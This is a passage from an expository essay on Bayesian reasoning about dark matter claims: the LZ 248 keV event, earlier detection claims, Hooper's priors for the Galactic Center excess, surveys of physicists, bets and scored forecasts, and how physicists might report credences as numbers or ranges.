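- In *Exothermic Dark Matter with a Dark Higgs* (2026), the particle starts in the heavier state and releases energy when it scatters, so fast particles are unnecessary. The same model is also meant to explain an excess of gamma rays from the centre of the galaxy.
- Elahi and Schwaller (2026), in *A Vector-Like Lepton Interpretation*, use ordinary scattering that depends on the spin of the nucleus. The particle's interaction with the Higgs boson would cause too many low-energy recoils, so they choose couplings for which it nearly vanishes.
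- *A Narrow Neutrino Window for the LZ Event* (2026) considers neutrinos, which would need a new interaction about 1,000 times as strong as the weak force.
- *The LZ event with a two-state dark matter halo* (2026) cites papers that invoke dark matter sped up by cosmic rays, disappearing neutrons and an extra dimension of space.

Most of these fits are approximate. LZ has not published its full likelihood, so *Simulation-Informed High-Velocity Dark Matter in the Effective Theory of Direct Detection* (2026) used a simpler event count instead and got limits that differ from LZ's by up to a factor of three. *Exothermic Dark Matter with a Dark Higgs* warns that with one event its preferred regions are not exact confidence regions.

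### What credit a fitted model can claim

A model whose parameters were chosen to give one event near 248 keV gets the full factor of 35, but its prior must include the chance that someone would have chosen them without seeing the event. Suppose a physicist already believes that the dark matter is a Higgsino and spreads credence in δ evenly over powers of ten from 100 keV to 1 GeV. Suppose also that values from 350 to 400 keV predict about one event, smaller values predict so many that LZ excludes them, and larger ones predict none. The range from 350 to 400 keV holds 1.4% of the credence and gets a factor of 35. The larger values hold 85% and get a factor of 1, since the event would then be background. The average factor over all values of δ is about 1.4.

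The event therefore hardly supports the Higgsino, but it helps a lot in deciding which Higgsino to look for. Given that the dark matter is a Higgsino, the credence that δ lies between 350 and 400 keV rises from 0.014 to 0.37.

The number of models does not add to the evidence. Suppose 100 models of high-energy recoils share the prior of 0.01 equally and each gets the full factor of 35. Their combined credence rises to 0.26, or 0.0026 each. A hundred more papers would divide the same total among more models, unless the papers showed that particles producing such recoils were more plausible than physicists had thought.

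Inelastic dark matter deserves more credit than a model invented in September 2026, because theorists had described it long before. *For Whom the Xenon Recoils* (2026) cites an older paper whose title describes inelastic dark matter as a way of discovering dark matter "at high recoil energy". LZ extended its search partly to test such models, which predicted where a signal might appear but not that one would.

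*Dark matter implications from the XENONnT and LZ data* (An, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had also fitted models to an earlier excess of high-energy recoils, using 7.3 tonne-years of data from several searches. It came out nine months before LZ's announcement, so its fits could not have been adjusted to the 248 keV event. If one of those fits, left unchanged, predicts about one such event, it deserves full credit for that event.

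### Data that would separate the explanations

More data from LZ will probably do the most to clarify what the event was. Berkeley Lab (2025) reports that LZ had collected 417 live days between March 2023 and April 2025. The 220 days of the new search appear to be part of these, which would leave about 197 days to search for a second event. If there is none, the factor of 9 for the spread-out prediction falls to about 5. If there is one, the factor rises to more than 200, provided the background estimate is right. A missing background source could also produce a second event, so a repeat would help to rule out a fluctuation but not an error in the background estimate.

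LZ plans to reach 1,000 live days. A model that predicts one event in 220 days predicts about 3.5 more in the remaining 780, and finding none would cut its Bayes factor from 35 to about 1.

A different detector would be a better check on errors specific to LZ. *A Peccei-Quinn Origin for Inelastic Electroweak Dark Matter after LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026) calls for an independent test with PandaX-4T or XENONnT, and explains that their older limits cannot simply be rescaled because those searches concentrated on low energies. The talk *Search for solar 8B neutrinos and light dark matter with PandaX-4T* (Zhang, 2026) reports that PandaX-4T stopped running in May 2026. But its slides list a final run of about 3 tonne-years separately from the published data, so a comparable search may need no new measurements. Neither detector would rule out an error shared by all three, since they all use xenon and its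 electron-recoil distribution might have a heavier tail than expected.

The energies of any further events would help to distinguish the models. *Boosted or Inelastic?* (2026) finds that inelastic models concentrate their recoils near the energy of the LZ event, and proposes comparing the share of recoils below 150 keV with the share expected from dark matter sped up by other particles. Very large splittings would also produce recoils at higher energies. According to *Mixing-suppressed inelastic dark matter* (2026), the lack of events between 350 and 590 keV already mildly disfavours splittings near 350 keV, and disfavours larger ones more strongly.

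Khan and Capozziello (2026), in *Nuclear interference versus dark sector excitation*, suggest using argon to distinguish between these two explanations. In one of the models that LZ favours, the particle interacts differently with protons and neutrons, and their contributions cancel in a xenon nucleus at about 211 to 214 keV. In argon the cancellation moves to about 350 or 425 keV, depending on the calculation, whereas the energy scale of an inelastic particle of 1,000 GeV would be only 8% higher than in xenon. They also expect the event rate to vary differently over the year under the two explanations.

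Some tests don't require dark matter to collide with anything in a detector. Higgsinos should annihilate into gamma rays of a single energy, which telescopes can look for. Particles like those of Elahi and Schwaller should collect in the Sun, annihilate there and send out neutrinos. The IceCube detector in Antarctica has found no such neutrinos, which already excludes part of the range that fits the LZ event.

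### Earlier claims of a detection

Several experiments have reported stronger evidence than this. DAMA/LIBRA in Italy looks for a yearly variation in the rate of small flashes in sodium iodide crystals. The Earth's motion around the Sun should make dark matter strike slightly faster and more often around the beginning of June. After 22 yearly cycles, the variation had a significance of 13.7 sigma. This shows that the rate varies over the year, but not that dark matter causes the variation. COSINE-100 in South Korea and ANAIS-112 in Spain use the same material, and in 2025 their combined data showed no such variation and disagreed with DAMA's result by 4.7 sigma. The cause of DAMA's variation is still unknown.

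CoGeNT, a germanium detector in a Minnesota mine, reported an excess of low-energy events in 2010 and signs of a yearly variation in 2011. Chiara Arina, Jan Hamann, Roberto Trotta and Yvonne Wong used Bayes factors to compare several explanations of the data. They found that dark matter was only weakly preferred to a model with no variation, but was favoured by odds of between 185 to 1 and 560 to 1 over models in which the variation had some other physical cause.

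Those large odds came mostly from the Occam factor, because dark matter fixed the timing of the variation in advance while the models with another cause left it open. But the odds were little evidence that the excess underneath the variation was real. In 2014 Jonathan Davis, Christopher McCabe and Céline Bœhm re-examined how CoGeNT had separated events inside the crystal from background events at its surface. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in that separation, the preference for dark matter fell below one sigma.

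CRESST, which uses calcium tungstate crystals in the same Italian laboratory as DAMA, reported 67 events in 2011 and said that known backgrounds could not account for them, at more than four sigma. In 2014 an upgraded detector did not confirm the excess.

Other Bayesian analyses of the time were more cautious. In 2011 Arina, Hamann and Wong found that XENON100, a predecessor of XENONnT, did not exclude the CoGeNT signal once they included the uncertainty in how xenon responds to very weak recoils. They also found it hard to make DAMA and CoGeNT agree on one particle. In a 2013 review Arina used a Bayes factor to test whether XENON100's null result was incompatible with the hints from the other experiments, and judged the result inconclusive. A conventional test of fit showed a discrepancy of about two sigma. The hints faded because experimenters built quieter detectors and studied their backgrounds,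 and the statistics could not have shown beforehand that this would happen.

The closest precedent for the LZ event is a 2013 result from CDMS, whose silicon detectors found three events where roughly 0.6 were expected from background. A fuller analysis that used the events' energies put the probability of background alone at 0.19%. The formula for counts favors the best dark matter model over background alone by a factor of about 10. Later that year LUX, LZ's predecessor, excluded the simplest dark matter explanation. In 2020 XENON1T found 285 low-energy electron recoils where it expected 232, an excess of more than three sigma that theorists attributed to axions and many other particles. XENONnT, with about a fifth of the background, found no excess in 2022.

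The LZ event has an advantage over these signals because its energy is far above the lowest that the detector can register. Most of the earlier signals appeared near their detectors' lower limits, where backgrounds are common and hard to model.

None of the five claims has led to a confirmed detection, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such claim a probability of 1/7, or 0.14, of being dark matter. This is probably too high, because the rule starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The figure already accounts for an experiment having announced a notable excess, so it should not be multiplied by the Bayes factor. It should be compared with the posteriors, which for a prior of 0.01 were 0.08 with the spread-out prediction and 0.26 with exactly one event predicted, before any allowance for a missing background.

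## Stating credences as a number, a range or a bet

Physicists who disagree about the LZ event differ mostly in their priors, which few of them publish. Hooper (2024), in *What makes a discovery?*, proposes that they state their priors openly and update them step by step. He thinks physicists already use priors informally. In 2016 two experiments at the LHC reported an excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV. By his calculation, chance alone would produce both excesses about five times in a million, yet even the strongest supporters of a new particle gave it about a 50% chance. The excess disappeared with more data. Four years earlier, physicists had accepted a somewhat stronger signal as the Higgs boson almost at once, because they had expected to find it.

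Hooper's main reason for publishing priors is that it makes them harder to adjust unconsciously. He suspects that some colleagues have a conclusion in mind and, without noticing, change their priors to keep it when new evidence arrives.

### Hooper's priors for the Galactic Center excess

Hooper's example is a gamma-ray signal that he helped to discover. The Fermi telescope detects more gamma rays of a few GeV from around the centre of the Milky Way than models of known sources predict. The excess could come from annihilating WIMPs, or from thousands of millisecond pulsars (old, rapidly spinning neutron stars) if most are too faint to see individually.

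Hooper sets his priors as of about 2008, before anyone had reported the excess. He gives 0.4 to dark matter being mainly a thermal relic, a particle left over from the hot early universe, as WIMPs would be. Given that, he gives 0.2 to a mass between 10 and 100 GeV and, given both, 0.7 to an annihilation rate within a factor of five of the expected one. The product, 0.056, is his prior that dark matter would produce a signal like this. His prior for pulsars is 0.10, the product of 0.2 for there being enough of them and 0.5 for their having the right distribution. That leaves about 0.84 for no such signal.

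The table follows his calculation. He gives the credences in the first, fourth and fifth rows, and the other two follow from his likelihoods.

| Evidence | Likelihood if dark matter | Likelihood if pulsars | Credence in dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi finds the excess | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| No direct detection by 2023 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| No bright pulsars found near the centre | 1 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
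| Too few X-ray binaries, from which such pulsars form | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Slight gamma-ray excess from dwarf galaxies | 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

If the dwarf galaxy excess grew to three sigma, his credence would be 0.998.

Every step is visible, so other people can check it. Hooper treats the missing pulsars and the missing X-ray binaries as independent evidence. But if the pulsars formed in an unusual way, they might be both fainter than usual and accompanied by few X-ray binaries. If failing to find one guaranteed failing to find the other, the credence in the fourth row would be 0.36 instead of 0.65.

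The last row also overstates the evidence for dark matter. The 0.13 is the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one observed, not the likelihood of the observed excess. Hooper puts the excess at 1.5 to 2 sigma. By the large-sample rule that limits the LZ event's likelihood ratio to about 320, an excess of 1.5 sigma can favour dark matter by a factor of at most 3.1, and one of 2 sigma by at most 7.4, both below Hooper's factor of 7.7.

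His example also lacks the protection he recommends, because he wrote down the priors for 2008 and 2013 from memory in 2023, when he already knew the results.

### The excess in 2026

The existence of the excess is now fairly secure. The Chinese satellite DAMPE has also detected it, and *Observations of the Fermi bubbles and the Galactic center excess* (2025) reports good agreement with Fermi. The shape of the excess should help to identify its cause, because annihilating dark matter would probably give a rounder glow than pulsars that follow the stars of the central bulge. But the inferred shape depends on how analysts model the other gamma rays from the region. Anwar, Pernica and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Reconciliation of Conflicting Galactic Center Excess Inferences*, found the excess with all 25 background models they tried, but the best-fitting shape varied with the model.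 *Stellar-like Galactic center excess challenges particle dark matter* (2025) favours the stellar shape.

The smoothness of the gamma-ray glow is another clue, since pulsars would make it slightly grainy. List, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On the Energy Distribution of the Galactic Center Excess' Sources*, trained a neural network on 790,000 simulated maps that included the energies of the gamma rays, which earlier analyses had ignored. The real map looked almost perfectly smooth. If pulsars produce the glow, there must be more than 35,000 of them, whereas a 2016 analysis implied about 200. Errors in the background model could reduce the required number about tenfold.

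Hooper expected dwarf galaxies to settle the question. *Legacy analysis of Milky Way dwarf spheroidal satellite galaxies* (2026) finds that their excess has become more significant with better background modelling and stricter data cuts, and still matches the signal from the galactic centre. A null result from the dwarfs would be less informative. Zathul (2026), in *Systematic Uncertainties and Their Impact on Gamma-Ray Searches for Dark Matter*, calculates that uncertainties most studies neglect would weaken the limits from dwarfs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. *Semi-analytic Inference of Satellite Densities in the Cold Dark Matter Model* (2026) concludes that Fermi's data on dwarfs will probably never rule out dark matter as the source.

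The biggest problem for Hooper's calculation is a third explanation, that the excess came from a fluctuation in the gamma rays produced by cosmic rays. He gave the excess a likelihood of about zero if neither dark matter nor pulsars produced it. In *The Galactic Center Gamma-Ray Excess and the Look-Elsewhere Effect*, Sands and Hopkins (2026) simulated the gamma rays that cosmic rays from supernovae produce in two galaxies like the Milky Way. Standard models assume that this emission is steady. In the simulations it fluctuated over about a million years, often by more than the Fermi excess, and at one moment the fluctuation resembled the excess in spectrum and shape. Sands and Hopkins do not estimate how often this would happen, and the centres of their galaxies form stars faster than the Milky Way's does.

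Even a small chance that cosmic rays imitate the signal matters, because this explanation starts with the 0.84 that Hooper set aside for no signal. It also predicts all three later failures to find bright pulsars, extra X-ray binaries or a WIMP in the detectors. If cosmic rays had a 1% chance of imitating the signal, their credence after those failures would be 0.25, and dark matter's would be 0.49 instead of 0.65. With a 5% chance, cosmic rays would have 0.62 and dark matter 0.25.

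### What surveys of physicists measure

Hooper is unusual in publishing numbers. Most of the evidence about what other physicists believe comes from surveys that ask them to choose one answer. In *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) asked people at a 2024 conference on black holes for the likely "predominant explanation for the apparent dark matter in the universe". Of the 151 participants, 85 completed the form and 70 gave a single answer to this question. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) polled 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* from July to September 2025, asking them to choose the "most likely candidate" for explaining galaxy rotation and related observations.

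| Answer | Copenhagen, 2024 | *Physics Magazine*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Light particles, such as axions | 11% | 17% |
| Heavy particles, such as WIMPs | 4% | 10% |
| Primordial black holes | 17% | 5% |
| Modified gravity | 1% | 12% |
| A hybrid of the above | 31% | 21% |
| Effects of quantum gravity | 4% | 10% |
| Other | 14% | 10% |
| No opinion | 16% | 15% |

Afshordi and colleagues report 53% for dark matter by adding the percentages for particles, black holes and hybrids. But modified gravity was also on the list, so a hybrid could include it. Without the hybrids, the total for dark matter is 33%.

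Neither sample represents physicists in general. Anyone who came across the *Physics Magazine* poll could answer it, and a conference on black holes probably attracts people who favor primordial black holes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The larger survey's margins of error, about one percentage point, reflect only the number of responses, not bias in who responded.

The share of people who choose an answer is also not a credence. Someone who gave 0.24 each to light particles, heavy particles and primordial black holes, and 0.28 to modified gravity, would choose modified gravity despite having a total credence of 0.72 in dark matter. A survey could avoid this by asking each person to divide 100 points among the answers.

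### Bets and scored forecasts

A bet commits someone more firmly than a survey answer does. Allzén quotes an interview in which the cosmologist Carlos Frenk said he was willing to bet that scientists would identify dark matter within five years, but they did not. Hooper bet in 2005 that someone would discover dark matter particles within a decade, and lost.

A bet measures the credence that something will happen by a deadline. For a detection, that is roughly the credence that the particle exists multiplied by the chance of finding it in time if it does. If Hooper bet at even odds, he must have thought a discovery by 2015 more likely than not. Yet he remembers that in about 2008 his credence in a thermal relic, detectable or not, was only 0.4. He may have got good odds, had other particles in mind as well or become more doubtful, or he may be remembering too low a number.

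Looser statements are even less informative. In 2018 the physicist Jodi Cooley, speaking to Leah Poffenberger for the American Physical Society, said of dark matter that she "would place most of my money on it being a particle". That implies a credence above one half, but the statement includes no odds, deadline or test, so nobody could settle the bet.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask for a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A common way to mark the answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If someone's credence is c and they report r, they should expect a score of

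c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

Only the first term depends on r, and it is smallest when r = c, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

No one can name a date by which we will know whether dark matter exists, so a forecasting platform can ask only about something like a WIMP detection by 2035. A physicist with a credence of 0.17 in WIMPs who expects a 0.3 chance of detection by then if they exist should answer 0.05. So should a colleague with a credence of 0.5 who puts that chance at 0.1. If nobody finds a WIMP, they get the same score despite their very different credences. Asking each of them for the chance of detection if WIMPs exist as well would reveal the difference.

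Some of Hooper's forecasts have a related problem. He gave a probability of 0.7 to a direct detection by 2023 if dark matter causes the excess, so nobody can score that forecast until the cause is known. More frequent forecasts of near-term results, such as the number of high-energy recoils in LZ's next data, would test a physicist's judgement about detectors and backgrounds within a few years, but not their prior for dark matter itself.

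### A range of credences

Hooper says he would not have objected much to a prior for a thermal relic as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.7. Some philosophers think that in such a case a person's own credence should be a range. Formally, the person has a set of priors, updates each by Bayes' theorem and reports the lowest and highest results. The philosopher James Joyce defended this view in 2010, arguing that evidence is often too vague to justify one exact credence. A prior of exactly 0.4 for a thermal relic seems to require knowledge that nobody had.

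The next table applies Hooper's likelihoods to both ends of his range and leaves his other priors as they were.

| Evidence so far | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.4 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The excess | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Also the failed searches | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Also the dwarf galaxies | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Also, if the dwarf excess reached three sigma | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The range of credences widens before it narrows. In every row, the odds of dark matter against pulsars are 14 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom, because evidence with agreed likelihoods multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The credences come together only because they are all approaching 1.

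This becomes a serious problem if the set includes every prior between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence favours a hypothesis by a factor of 1,000. A prior of 0.0001 rises to 0.09, but a prior of one in a billion rises only to one in a million. Every posterior between 0 and 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the range still runs from 0 to 1, and no amount of such evidence will narrow it.

Defenders of ranges therefore have to exclude some priors, and choosing the limits takes as much judgement as choosing a single number. The lower limit can matter a great deal. If Hooper had also allowed a prior of 0.01, the bottom of the range after the dwarf galaxy evidence would be 0.26 instead of 0.64.

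### The case for a single number

One argument for ranges is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin with an unknown bias. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference shows up in how the credence would change. After ten heads in a row, the credence in another head would still be 0.5 for the fair coin, but 11/12, or about 0.92, for the other coin if every bias was equally probable at the start. A physicist can likewise show how much evidence supports a credence by saying how particular results would change it.

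Another reply is that someone undecided between priors can average them. Equal weights on 0.05 and 0.7 give 0.375, close to Hooper's 0.4. Those who prefer ranges object that the weights are no better justified than a single prior would be.

The philosopher Adam Elga gave a more practical argument against ranges in 2010. Suppose a physicist's credence that dark matter causes the excess is the range from 0.19 to 0.77. One bet pays $15 if dark matter is the cause and loses $10 if it is not, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. The first bet is worth taking at any credence above 0.4 and the second at any credence below 0.6, so a physicist with a single credence will find at least one of them worth taking. With the range, however, the first looks bad at 0.19 and the second at 0.77. If the physicist may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in the range,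 they may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

Defenders of ranges can answer that the physicist should judge the two bets together, since every prior in the set favours taking both. This works if both offers are known in advance, but in decisions about research they often aren't. A funding agency must make one choice in any case, so it needs either a single number or a rule for choosing within the range. A range is still useful for checking whether the choice depends on the prior. If every prior in the range favours the same experiment, the agency doesn't have to settle on a single prior first.

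### Belief and reasons to keep searching

The choice of which experiment to build depends on costs and the chance of a result as well as on credence. In 1977 Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and argued that scientists can reasonably work on a theory they do not accept if it is making rapid progress.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina 2025) models a researcher with many possible projects, of which at most one will succeed. Each is equally likely to succeed, but some cost far more than others. As with the letter in the desk, each failure lowers the credence that any project will succeed but raises the credence in each untried one. The paper proves that a researcher who finds the search worth starting should never stop before succeeding, though the effort should shrink towards zero as the remaining projects become more expensive. It also warns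 that outsiders may mistake this persistence for stubbornness.

Their result depends on the projects being equally likely, so it need not hold if researchers try the most promising ones first.

The chance of a discovery can differ from the credence, as a choice between two experiments shows. In the five-hypothesis example, WIMPs have an initial credence of 0.50 and axions 0.15, and the prior used here spreads WIMP cross-sections evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ cm². A new xenon detector would search from LZ's limit down to 10⁻⁴⁹ cm², and a new axion experiment would cover 30% of the possible axion masses.

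| WIMP prior | Credence in WIMPs now | Credence in axions now | Chance that the xenon detector finds a WIMP | Chance that the axion experiment finds an axion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ cm² | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁴² to 10⁻⁵⁴ cm² | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With the first prior, the xenon detector has the better chance of a detection, although WIMPs now have less credence than axions. Before any searches, a range of cross-sections of the same size would have had only a 0.07 chance of containing the WIMP, so the next test is now more valuable even though the theory has lost more than half its credence. The physicist with the second prior believes in WIMPs more strongly but has less reason to build the detector, because it cannot reach most of the remaining cross-sections.

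Costs can reverse the choice. If the xenon detector costs twice as much as the axion experiment, the axion experiment offers a better chance of discovery per dollar under either prior. An agency might also value one discovery more than the other, or prefer an experiment whose null result would change credences a lot.

A test that takes little extra work can be worth doing even at a low credence. Michelman (2026), in *The Search for a Top Dark Matter Candidate Was Losing Hope*, reports that physicists had grown weary of WIMPs before the LZ event but are now cautiously optimistic, and that scientists at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory are trying to confirm the event. XENONnT, at the same laboratory, already has data to search, so someone who gives the event only a 0.08 chance of being dark matter can consistently support the search.

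### How to report a credence

A published credence is most useful if other people can recalculate it with their own judgements. This requires four things:

- the partition, meaning the list of hypotheses, worded so that exactly one is true, with a catch-all
- the prior for each hypothesis, and the date on which the physicist wrote it down
- the detection chance for each search, with any assumptions that several searches share
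- how far the answer moves when each of these changes.

For Hooper's final credence of 0.93 that dark matter produces the Galactic Center excess, the last item would look like this:

| Change | Credence in dark matter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Prior for a thermal relic is 0.05 instead of 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Direct searches had a 0.95 chance of success instead of 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Cosmic rays had a 5% chance of imitating the signal | 0.72 |
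| The missing pulsars and X-ray binaries count as one failure | 0.81 |
| The dwarf galaxy excess counts for a factor of 3.1 instead of 7.7 | 0.85 |
| All five changes together | 0.01 |

Each change is defensible and, on its own, leaves dark matter as the most probable cause. A direct detection chance of 0.95, for example, is close to the 0.94 that Ellis and colleagues' projection implies for ten simple WIMP models. Together, the changes make dark matter very improbable. A physicist who tests the inputs only one at a time could therefore report a range of 0.64 to 0.93 and badly understate the uncertainty. The physicist should also report at least one case in which several inputs change at once.
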